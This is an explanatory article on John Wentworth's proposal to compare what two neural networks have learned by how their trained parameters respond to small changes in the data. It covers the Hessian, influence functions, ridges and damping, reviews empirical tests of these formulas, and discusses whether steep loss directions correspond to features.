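# Comparing what two neural networks have learned by how their parameters respond to changes in the data

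## The question and the proposed test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples, such as the correct digit for each of 60,000 images of handwriting. Two people can separately train networks on the same examples, and both networks can answer correctly, but it is harder to tell whether they have learned the same things. Everything training did is in the parameters, but the two networks' parameters have no visible relation to each other and may even differ in number.

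John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed a way to compare what two neural networks have learned in *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Because both networks' parameters depend on the same data, one can work out how each network's parameters would shift if the data changed slightly, then check whether a change that moves the first network in an important direction does the same to the second. The only known trial, which Wentworth ran on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, did not support the idea, because a handful of hard images dominated every effect.

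### Networks, loss and steep directions

A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and one more parameter called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the neurons of the next layer. The architecture of a network is the number of its neurons and the pattern of connections between them. Training changes only the parameters, which together form one long list, θ.

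The loss is a single number that measures the network's error on the training data. Its gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. A training program computes the gradient, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A network with two parameters, a and b, is small enough to picture. It multiplies an input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. If it has one training example, with input 1 and correct answer 1, its loss can be defined as ½(ab − 1)². Plotting this loss as height above the plane of a and b gives a surface with a curved valley. The loss is zero along the valley floor, where ab = 1, as at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼). Training stops at whatever point on the floor it reaches.

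Suppose it stops at (1, 1), at the bottom of a valley. The gradient there is zero, so the slope is the same in every direction, but the curvature still differs. Raising both parameters by 0.1 increases the loss to about 0.022. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by the same amount increases it to only 0.00005, which is over four hundred times less.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, and it gives the curvature of the loss in any direction. In the example, all four entries are 1. The eigenvectors of H are the directions it stretches without turning, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. Here the eigenvalue is 2 for (1, 1), which leads up the valley's side, and 0 for (1, −1), which leads along the floor.

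A steep direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian with a large eigenvalue. Researchers often call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness, as Wang and Roberts (2024) do in *Can Stability be Detrimental?* The valley floor is the connected set of parameter settings that fit the data equally well. Wentworth calls this set the ridge, which suits the same landscape turned upside down, with training as a climb.

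Real networks can have millions of parameters or more, and their ridges have many dimensions. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained small networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and looked for large regions around the trained parameters where the outputs on the data stay constant or nearly so. They changed one layer at a time and found that in the second and third layers of their accurate networks, between 16 and 64 percent of the independent directions had no first-order effect on the outputs. In one example, they could move about 300 times farther along such directions than along random ones before the outputs changed noticeably. The picture of a broad flat floor with some steep sides therefore seems about right, at least for networks of this size.

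### Why one cannot compare the parameters directly

The points (1, 1) and (2, ½) differ in both entries, but the network turns x into x at both, because doubling one parameter and halving the other cancels out. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many changes of this kind in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Rescaling also leaves the function unchanged in large networks if the fixed curve in the neurons is of a suitable type. With any curve, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the list of parameters but leaves the function exactly the same.

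*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of possible reorderings at 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image-recognition network. For comparison, an upper estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. The ordering a network ends up with depends only on the randomness in its training run. The seventh parameter of one network and the seventh of another are therefore no more related than any two parameters picked at random.

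For two networks of the same architecture, one can partly undo this. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that reorder the neurons of one network to line up with the other's. They used these to join two separately trained image classifiers by a straight line through parameter space with no barrier of higher loss along it. But reordering cannot pair every neuron when one network has more neurons than the other. If a second toy network multiplies its input by three parameters and outputs pqrx, the first network has no parameter to match with r.

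Researchers usually compare the networks' activations instead of their parameters. They feed the same inputs to both networks, record the activations in a layer of each, and score how similar they are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many scores in use, most of which ignore the order of the neurons because researchers take that order to be arbitrary. Some scores pair up neurons. Others compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network, so the layers can differ in size. In an early study that paired neurons, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts. Each classified just under 59 percent of the test images correctly. When the researchers paired first-layer neurons from two of the networks by how closely their activations correlated,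 the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, which suggests that the networks shared some features but that others had no good counterpart.

Such scores are easy to compute but harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that they can rise with the width and depth of the networks even when the activations are unrelated. It corrects for this by shuffling how inputs are paired across the two networks and using the resulting scores as a baseline. The agreement that remains after this correction is mainly about which inputs are near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the restriction to near neighbours because it also finds agreement on the links that connect the whole set of inputs. However, it too finds much weaker agreement on distances.

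*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. It presents networks that compute exactly the same function although their patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated, and networks that compute different functions although their patterns are highly correlated. On that evidence, an activation score, low or high, does not show whether two networks compute the same thing, which leaves room for a comparison that works some other way.

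### The instrument Wentworth wanted

Wentworth came to the problem through the natural abstraction hypothesis, a theory about concepts that he set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It starts from the claim that most physical systems affect things far away from them only through summaries much simpler than the systems themselves. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. For balls bouncing in a sealed box, the summary is their number, their total energy and the volume of the box, because chaos wipes out all other information. Its further claims are that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will converge on roughly the same ones.

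Wentworth argued that if all this holds, it would greatly simplify AI alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the positions of particles, so anyone who wants an AI system to respect human wishes has to find those things among the system's concepts. Shared summaries would make it possible to match human concepts to the system's.

He wanted an instrument to test this, and he modeled it on the thermometer. *The Pragmascope Idea* explains that thermometers are useful because when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms, whatever they are made of. One can imagine a different physics, in which heat always flows from red things to blue things, from blue to green, and from green back to red. No single number per object could then predict which way heat would flow. A measuring device needs a regularity like the one in real heat flow.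 For a device that measures concepts, the regularity would be that different learners converge on the same summaries.

Wentworth named the device a pragmascope, from the Greek *pragma*, "thing". It would probably be a computer program that takes in a trained network, perhaps along with its data, and returns the summaries that the network has learned. Two networks trained on the same data should yield overlapping sets of summaries. Networks with the same summaries should predict the same things accurately on new data, and a network should do badly on questions about any concept missing from its summaries. Wentworth had only guesses about what form the summaries should take. For early experiments, he suggested putting that question off and translating directly between the internals of two networks. His example was the test with altered data.

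### The protocol and its prediction

Wentworth's post and his replies to readers under it give the following procedure.

1. Train two networks of different architecture on the same data until both reach zero loss. Both should also do well on test examples kept out of training.
2. Take the steep directions of the first network. For each of them, compute the data change dx that would shift the first network's trained parameters a small way along it.
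3. Compute the parameter response dθ of the second network to the same dx, that is, the shift that this data change would cause in the second network's trained parameters.
4. Compare each dθ with the second network's own steep directions. The prediction is that they will approximately match.

One reader asked whether a "small change in data" meant modifying one example and then taking one more training step. Wentworth replied with a formula in which every training input changes at once, and the response, dθ, is the resulting change in the best-fitting parameters. For MNIST, a single dx would consist of small changes to the pixels of all 60,000 training images, and the labels would stay the same. Neither network has to be retrained, because the formula gives dθ from derivatives at the trained parameters.

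The toy networks can illustrate these steps, though this example does not come from the post. Suppose the first network is abx, trained to the point (1, 1), and the second is pqrx, trained to (1, 1, 1). The first network's steep direction is (1, 1), so the next step is to find a data change that would raise both a and b by 0.01. Lowering the training input from 1 to 0.98 does this. The correct answer is still 1, so the product ab has to grow by about 2 percent, and the smallest parameter change that achieves this raises a and b by about 0.01 each. With the same altered input, the second network's product pqr must also grow by about 2 percent, and the smallest change raises p, q and r by about 0.0067 each. That is a shift along (1, 1, 1), the second network's steep direction. The test has therefore matched a network with two parameters to a network with three without pairing their individual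 parameters.

The match was also guaranteed, because with a single training example each network has only one steep direction, and the shift must follow it. With thousands of examples, a network has many directions, ranging from very steep to barely curved. A dx taken from the first network's steepest direction might well move the second along one of its shallow ones, so the prediction could fail. Wentworth didn't specify how close the two directions must be to count as a match, beyond the word "approximately".

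Requiring zero loss makes the procedure easier to define. It also makes a ridge likely, because a network that fits all its data perfectly presumably has more parameters than it needs, so Wentworth expected some of them to be free to vary. Requiring different architectures makes the test relevant to the hypothesis, which covers a broad class of learners, since two networks with the same architecture might agree only because they share it.

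Wentworth acknowledged that the test compares everything one network has learned with everything the other has learned, without dividing either into separate concepts, so even a perfect match would fall short of a pragmascope. The comparison is also an approximation, valid for small changes near the trained parameters. He still thought it would be a very well-grounded place to start translating between networks. One reader doubted this, arguing that two networks with zero loss must behave almost identically on the data anyway.

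## How trained parameters respond to a change in the data

Wentworth's test uses a formula to estimate the parameter response because retraining on the altered data would be slow, and the randomness of training could easily hide a small shift. The derivation is short and works well at a simple minimum, but ridges complicate it, and in deep networks the estimates have been accurate in some cases but not others.

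### Deriving the response

The loss L depends on the parameters θ and on the training inputs x, which for MNIST form a list of about 47 million pixel values. At a minimum, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is zero. Suppose the inputs now change by a small amount dx. This changes the gradient by (∂²L/∂θ∂x) dx, where the matrix ∂²L/∂θ∂x gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes with each input value. A shift dθ in the parameters also changes the gradient, by H dθ, because the Hessian is the gradient's rate of change as the parameters move. The shifted parameters are a minimum for the altered data only if the two changes cancel:

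H dθ = −(∂²L/∂θ∂x) dx

This is an application of the implicit function theorem. It holds to first order, so it ignores products and squares of the small quantities dx and dθ. If H is invertible, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the parameter response dθ.

The formula can be checked on a network with one parameter, θ, and output θx. Its one training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, so training with the loss ½(θx − 6)² ends at θ = 3. The curvature there is x² = 4, and the gradient, (θx − 6)x, increases with x at a rate of 2θx − 6 = 6. Raising the input from 2 to 2.02 should therefore shift θ by −6 × 0.02 / 4 = −0.03, to 2.97. The exact answer is 6/2.02, or about 2.9703. The estimate is poor for a large change. If the input rises to 3, the formula gives θ = 1.5, but the true value is 2.

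### The special case of zero loss

Wentworth stated this general formula, along with a more specific one for networks trained to zero loss. To get from one to the other, write the total loss as a sum of terms Lₙ(fₙ), where fₙ is the network's output on example n. By the chain rule, H then has two parts. One contains the curvature of each Lₙ, written Lₙ″, multiplied by first derivatives of the output. The other contains the slope of each Lₙ multiplied by second derivatives of the output. At zero loss every Lₙ is at its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero and the second part vanishes. The same happens in ∂²L/∂θ∂x, which leaves Wentworth's formula:

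(∑ Lₙ″ (∂fₙ/∂θ)(∂fₙ/∂θ)ᵀ) dθ = −∑ Lₙ″ (∂fₙ/∂θ)(∂fₙ/∂xₙ) dxₙ

The zero-loss formula can be inaccurate when the training loss is not zero. Suppose the network θx has two training examples, both with input 1, but with correct answers 1 and 3. The best fit is θ = 2, which leaves an error on each example. If the input of the first example rises to 1.01, the general formula gives a shift in θ of −0.015, which is almost exactly right, while the zero-loss formula gives −0.01.

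Researchers usually train digit classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low confidence in the correct answer. This loss approaches zero but never reaches it. As it does so, its slope and curvature shrink at about the same rate, so the terms that the zero-loss formula drops may not be negligible compared with the ones it keeps.

For squared loss, one can simplify further, though Wentworth's post does not take this step. With Lₙ = ½(fₙ − yₙ)², where yₙ is the correct answer, every Lₙ″ is 1. Collect the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the parameters in the parameter Jacobian J, and their derivatives with respect to the inputs in the input gradient G. The formula becomes JᵀJ dθ = −JᵀG dx. If the network has enough parameters to adjust its output on each example independently, Jᵀ drops out of both sides:

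J dθ = −G dx

The right side contains G dx, the change in the outputs that the altered inputs would cause if the parameters stayed fixed. The left side is the change in the outputs that the parameter shift causes. The two changes cancel, which keeps every answer correct. In the one-parameter example, raising the input by 0.02 raises the output by 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, and lowering θ by 0.03 brings it back down by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06.

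### Altering an example and removing it

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave the same formula for altering one training input. Influence functions are a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, which Koh and Liang adapted to machine learning. Their derivation moves a little weight from the original example z to an altered copy of it. For a small alteration δ, the parameters shift by about

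−(1/n) H⁻¹ [∂²L(z)/∂θ∂x] δ

where n is the number of examples and L(z) the loss on z alone. The factor 1/n appears because they average the loss over examples instead of adding it up. Summing this expression over every altered input gives the general formula again.

Most later work on influence functions instead leaves an example unchanged and varies its weight in the loss. Giving z a small extra weight ε shifts the parameters by −H⁻¹ (∂L(z)/∂θ) ε, and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. This shift depends on the example's gradient, whereas the shift from altering the example depends on how that gradient changes with the input.

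At zero loss, each example's gradient is zero, so reweighting or removing any example has no first-order effect on the parameters, because the network still fits all the others perfectly. Altering an input does have an effect, since the old parameters no longer fit it. In the networks Wentworth specified, all the usual removal scores would be zero, but his data changes would still move the parameters.

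Removing an example is also a large change for a first-order formula. In the example with correct answers 1 and 3, removing the first example moves the best θ from 2 to 3, but the formula predicts 2.5 because it uses the curvature of the full data, and the removal halves that curvature. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) describes such underestimates as systematic, both for groups of examples and for single examples with a large effect.

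### What a ridge leaves undetermined

All this assumes that H has an inverse. On a ridge it has none, because the curvature is zero in at least one direction. Adding any movement in that direction to dθ leaves H dθ unchanged. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) makes this point for a general class of problems in which one optimisation depends on the result of another.

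A change in the data may not determine a unique change in the parameters. Suppose the input to the network abx, with a = b = 1, falls from 1 to 0.98. To first order, the network fits the altered example equally well if both parameters rise by 0.01, if only a rises by 0.02, or if a rises by 0.05 and b falls by 0.03.

Vicol and colleagues use the smallest of the possible responses as the standard one. It can be computed with the pseudo-inverse of H, written H⁺, which acts as an ordinary inverse in the curved directions and gives zero in the flat ones. For the network at (1, 1), this response is the shift (0.01, 0.01).

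The smallest response depends on the network's position on the ridge. The network computes the same function at (2, ½) as at (1, 1). At (1, 1), the smallest response to the data change raises both a and b by 1 percent. At (2, ½), the smallest response to the same change is about (0.0024, 0.0094), which raises a by 0.12 percent and b by 1.9 percent. Choosing the smallest response with the pseudo-inverse therefore needs some justification beyond convenience.

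One justification for using the smallest response is that it reasonably predicts how a trained network's parameters would change if someone altered the data slightly and trained it a little longer. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the minimum nearest its starting point. The prediction is much less reasonable for a network that starts again from random parameters.

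Even for the original training run, the pseudo-inverse omits something. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, followed the effect of reweighting an example through every step of training. The same can be done for a data change. Each step subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from the parameters, so the response r after one step becomes

r − η (H r + (∂²L/∂θ∂x) dx)

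after the next. Once r stops changing, the part in brackets must be zero, which is the formula derived above. But H r contains nothing along the flat directions, so any response that has built up there during earlier training stays.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a version of this for reweighting. If training converges to a minimum and some technical conditions hold, the response converges to the pseudo-inverse answer plus a component along the ridge. That component in general depends on the history of the run. One condition is that the reweighted example's gradient has no component along the ridge, because otherwise the response grows without limit. A data change at zero loss automatically satisfies the equivalent condition, because the right side of Wentworth's formula is built from the same output gradients as H.

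The pseudo-inverse removes the flat (ridge) part of a response, so the response will lie closer to the steep directions than a random direction in parameter space would. A fair baseline for a match would therefore be a random direction with its flat part removed in the same way.

The usual alternative is damping, which adds a small number λ to every eigenvalue of H so that the inverse exists. The response along a direction with curvature h is then proportional to 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h. This barely changes the response along directions of high curvature but suppresses it along directions of low curvature. With λ = 0.001, the response falls by about 0.05 percent where the curvature is 2 and by 91 percent where it is 0.0001. Bae and colleagues show that damping amounts to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters, and compare its effect to stopping the retraining early.

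Some damping is hard to avoid in large networks. H is too big to store, so programs approximate its inverse with a series that they cut short, and Vicol and colleagues show that this has nearly the same effect as damping. The amount of damping can also be easy to overlook. Koh and Liang reported that one approximate algorithm was more accurate than another, and Bae and colleagues traced the difference in accuracy to different damping strengths in the software.

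The result of Wentworth's test depends partly on λ. Without damping, dividing by small curvatures can make the shallow directions dominate dθ, while strong damping nearly removes them. A match would be convincing only if it held across a range of λ values.

### How well the predictions hold in deep networks

Most tests of these formulas involve removing training examples, retraining the network, and comparing the actual change in loss on a test example with the predicted change. The result is usually a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

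Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes in loss agreed closely for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. They also tested a small convolutional network, a type of image classifier, with 2,616 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not fully converged, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

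This result didn't extend well to other networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a network small enough for them to compute H exactly, trained on a set of flower measurements called Iris. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, H had no inverse, and the correlation was only 0.51 even with damping. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

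The pattern was similar on MNIST. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 for a small convolutional network with weight decay and 0.41 without it. For ResNet50, it was 0.24 with weight decay and 0.08 without it. Results were less consistent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where some networks did better without weight decay. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

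Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, which tends to remove ridges. The formulas therefore did best on small networks with few flat directions, while Wentworth's test requires networks that fit their data exactly and probably have many flat directions. But the retraining results used to judge the formulas were themselves unreliable for the largest network. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

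Bae and colleagues asked where the disagreement comes from. For each of a range of networks, they removed a random training example, retrained, and repeated this 20 times with different examples. They then split the gap between the influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from random parameters can end at a different minimum from continued training.
2. Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters.
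3. Most networks have not reached a minimum when training stops, so further training changes them even if the data stay the same.
4. The formula treats the network as linear in its parameters.
5. Programs solve the equation for dθ only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, the errors from linearity and from the approximate solution were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions fairly accurately predict the result of a different procedure. This procedure continues training from the current parameters to raise the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and movement away from the current parameters. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function. The table gives the correlations between the influence estimates and the results of each procedure on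 MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, the individual figures are rough, but the last column is consistently high. This is moderately encouraging for the use of dθ in Wentworth's test, which describes a trained network as it is and does not need to forecast a new training run. The test depends most on the linear approximation holding, and Bae and colleagues found that the approximation improves as networks get wider. But it gets sharply worse as more of the data is removed, which may be a problem for a test that changes every training input at once, even slightly.

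First-order prediction can also predict the results of retraining if it accounts for the whole training run. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the exact derivative of a network's final output with respect to the weight of each training example by working back through every training step. They kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. When they dropped a random 1 percent of the data for ResNet-9, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

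This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from using only the end point of training. But the method requires smooth training, in which a small change in the data weights does not abruptly change the derivative. Many standard training routines are not smooth, though one can often build a smooth version. Mlodozeniec and colleagues are less optimistic about predicting individual runs. They argue that training can be so chaotic that a tiny change in the data makes it end in a quite different region, even if the random choices stay the same. They prefer to predict how the spread of possible outcomes would shift. One of their concerns is that removing an example can change when all the others appear in training. Altering inputs instead avoids this problem because the number of examples stays the same.

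### Combined changes and larger models

To first order, the effect of changing many inputs together is the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested a related assumption, that loss changes nearly linearly with small changes in the parameters, on nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They added a small set of parameters to each model, trained these on a mixture of five tasks, and then moved the added parameters directly instead of changing the data. For movements along the gradient, the curved part of the change in loss was typically less than a tenth of the linear part in every model, up to the longest step in their main test, 0.01. For random movements, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.70 and 1.00.

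Pairs of updates were less predictable. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took one training step on task A and one on task B, then repeated the steps in the opposite order. In 15 of 41 combinations of model, random seed and task pair, the end points differed by at least a tenth of the total movement, even though that movement was shorter than 0.01. Order matters because a step on one task changes the other task's gradient by an amount that depends on that task's curvature. The distance at which order began to matter varied at least 650-fold, so no single size of change was small enough for every case and still large enough to be useful.

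Their calculation of the order effect from second derivatives was nearly exact when it used the same data as the steps. When it used different samples, the predicted direction was almost unrelated to the actual one. The experiment is only indirectly relevant to Wentworth's test, since the models were not at a minimum and the test applies each data change separately. Still, it is a reason to compute H and the response on the full training set rather than estimate them from a small sample to save time.

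Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, studied models of the GPT-2 type trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed the training sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the cases that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, which suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model the pattern or fact. They then looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence on the model's preference for the correct version of a test sentence over an incorrect one.

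For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the same pattern. The figure was 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", although a plain keyword search found them perfectly, and at most 35 percent for facts. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, as when "the boy hurt his knee" supported "the boy hurt himself". Of the three approximations to H tested, the one that ignored curvature was consistently the weakest, so curvature does seem to carry useful information at this scale. But the experiments used only one random seed for training, and finding relevant sentences is an easier test than predicting dθ correctly.

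Almost all of this evidence concerns removing or reweighting training examples. The experiment closest to Wentworth's case is an attack in which Koh and Liang altered training images. They trained the top layer of an image-recognition network on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, and the network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they used the formula for altered inputs to look for an invisible change to a single training image that would flip the network's answer after retraining. They succeeded for 57 percent, and when they altered ten training images, they succeeded for 590 of the 591.

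The formula therefore gives usable directions for altering data, at least when only the top layer learns and the loss has a single minimum. Koh and Liang did not try it on a network that learns in every layer, nor did they alter all the inputs at once. A reader of Wentworth's post suggested changing the training data by dx, training a network on the result, and seeing how large dx can get before the predicted effect disappears.

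## What the steep directions of the loss represent

Wentworth's test treats the steep directions of the loss as the important ones, so a match is only as meaningful as those directions are. In a network that fits its data perfectly, a steep direction is a parameter change that strongly affects the outputs on the training examples. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) made the stronger claim that each steep direction corresponds to a combination of features in the network. The algebra behind this claim is mostly sound, but only a few small experiments support the idea that the combinations are meaningful.

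### The Hessian at a perfect fit

At zero loss, the part of the Hessian that contains second derivatives of the outputs vanishes. For squared loss, what remains is the matrix on the left side of the simplified formula for dθ, built from the parameter Jacobian J, whose rows are the gradients of the outputs:

H = JᵀJ

A small parameter step v changes the outputs by Jv, to first order, and raises the loss by ½vᵀHv. Since H = JᵀJ, this increase is half the sum of the squared output changes. In the toy network abx, trained to (1, 1) on the input 1, J is the single row (1, 1), so a step along the valley floor leaves the output unchanged to first order.

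For other losses, H = JᵀMJ at a perfect fit, where the matrix M contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) calls JᵀMJ the Gauss–Newton matrix. Researchers often measure this matrix instead of H, even away from a perfect fit, where the two differ.

### Features as derivatives

McDougall and colleagues illustrate their claim with a very small network:

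f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x)

The derivatives of the output with respect to the three parameters are 1, x and cos(x), and the post treats these as the network's features. For squared loss, the Hessian then contains the sum of each product of two features over the training inputs:

| | 1 | x | cos(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | ∑1 | ∑x | ∑cos(x) |
| **x** | ∑x | ∑x² | ∑x cos(x) |
| **cos(x)** | ∑cos(x) | ∑x cos(x) | ∑cos²(x) |

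Each entry is the inner product of two features. If it is zero, the features are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap on this data. The inner product of a feature with itself is its squared size.

The post leaves the data unspecified, but three training inputs, −π/2, 0 and π/2, are enough to work the example through. On these, cos(x) takes the values 0, 1 and 0. The feature x is orthogonal to the other two, while 1 and cos(x) overlap at the middle input. The Hessian has these eigenvectors:

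| Direction (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂) | Combination of features | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | x | 4.93 |
| (0.92, 0, 0.38) | 0.92 + 0.38 cos(x) | 3.41 |
| (−0.38, 0, 0.92) | −0.38 + 0.92 cos(x) | 0.59 |

The three combinations are orthogonal, and each eigenvalue is the sum of its combination's squared values over the data. This matches McDougall and colleagues' general claim that the eigenvectors are orthogonal combinations of features and the eigenvalues are the sizes of those combinations (strictly, their squared sizes).

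An eigenvalue of zero means the network has fewer independent features than parameters. Without the middle example, cos(x) would be zero on all the remaining data, and θ₂ could take any value without affecting the fit. McDougall and colleagues conclude that, at least close to a minimum, the number and size of the independent features determine how broad it is.

### Objections to calling them features

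Spencer Becker-Kahn, a researcher who commented on the post, objected that it never defines "feature". The post seems to use the word for any entry of the output's gradient. This looks natural in the example because the output is linear in the parameters, so its derivatives don't depend on them. In most networks, the derivatives do depend on the parameters.

Bushnaq replied that a feature is a function from the network's input to the activation of a neuron, or of a linear combination of neurons. For very small parameter changes, a deep network behaves like one big linear layer, so a feature in an earlier layer appears in the gradient in the form it would have in the final layer.

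In abx, the derivative with respect to b is ax, the activation of the hidden neuron. The derivative with respect to a is bx, the input multiplied by the later weight. So the derivatives are plain activations only for the last layer's weights. For earlier weights, they also depend on how strongly the later layers respond, and I would not expect someone looking for a "dog detector" to have that quantity in mind.

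Becker-Kahn also doubted that calculations of this kind could reveal much specific to neural networks. In a comment on Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), a related post about ridges, Becker-Kahn noted that the mathematics consisted of simple, well-established facts about smooth functions, and that it would be surprising if they led to a non-trivial discovery about deep learning. Hebbar answered that the mathematics was only preparation for a claim about how networks discard information. Bushnaq described the feature calculation only as a hint that this might be the right way to measure independence. Becker-Kahn's objection seems correct about the formula alone. H = JᵀJ also holds for a polynomial fitted by least squares, so it cannot by itself show that a network's steep directions are concepts.

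The two sides also disagreed about networks with several outputs, such as one score per digit. McDougall and colleagues treat the second derivative of the loss as a single number in front of the sum. Becker-Kahn pointed out that with several outputs it becomes a matrix, the M in JᵀMJ. Bushnaq asked whether any loss used in practice has terms that mix different outputs, since without them M only weights some outputs more than others. Becker-Kahn then agreed the problem was less important than it had seemed.

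That may have conceded too much, because the usual loss for classifiers does mix outputs. If a network turns its raw scores into probabilities p and trains with the cross-entropy loss, the second derivative with respect to the scores of two different classes i and j is −pᵢpⱼ. Hebbar acknowledged in the comments on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that raw scores break the assumption. Replacing J with M^½J repairs the algebra, though neither discussion mentions this. M has a square root because cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so H = (M^½J)ᵀ(M^½J). The "features" then include a weighting that depends on the network's confidence.

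### Patterns over the training examples

A steep direction has one entry per parameter, so one cannot directly compare the steep directions of two networks of different sizes. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a matrix, pairs each steep direction with something one can compare. It writes J as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions in parameter space. The columns of U are orthogonal patterns over the training data, with one entry for each output on each example. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values. A direction v, its pattern u and their singular value σ satisfy two equations:

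Jv = σu and Jᵀu = σv

Combining Jv = σu and Jᵀu = σv gives JᵀJv = σ²v, so v is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue σ². It also gives JJᵀu = σ²u, so the pattern u is an eigenvector of the tangent kernel JJᵀ, with the same eigenvalue. A step along v changes the training outputs in proportion to u.

In the cosine example, the steepest direction has the pattern (−0.71, 0, 0.71), so moving along it lowers the first output and raises the last. The second pattern, (0.5, 0.71, 0.5), raises all three outputs. The third pattern, (−0.5, 0.71, −0.5), raises the middle output and lowers the other two.

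The tangent kernel measures how similarly two training examples respond to a tiny parameter update, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Its entry for the inputs −π/2 and π/2 is about −1.47, so a gradient step that raises the output on one lowers the output on the other.

Suppose two architectures, abx and pqrx, both train on the inputs 1 and 2, with correct answers 1 and 2. Their steep directions are still (1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which have different numbers of entries, but both correspond to the same pattern, proportional to (1, 2). For a digit classifier with ten outputs, a pattern over MNIST has 600,000 entries whatever the architecture. The patterns depend on how the network is parameterised as well as on its function, because the tangent kernel depends on both.

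### Whether the patterns correspond to known features

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether the top patterns align with features that researchers can identify independently. The first test used a small network that adds two numbers, a and b, and keeps the remainder after division by 29. Researchers already knew that such a network represents the numbers as sine and cosine waves of 14 frequencies, then combines these into waves in the sum a + b.

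The tangent kernel's largest eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. Lin scored the overlap between each block and each family of 28 waves, so a perfect score was 28. The first block scored 27.5 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random patterns.

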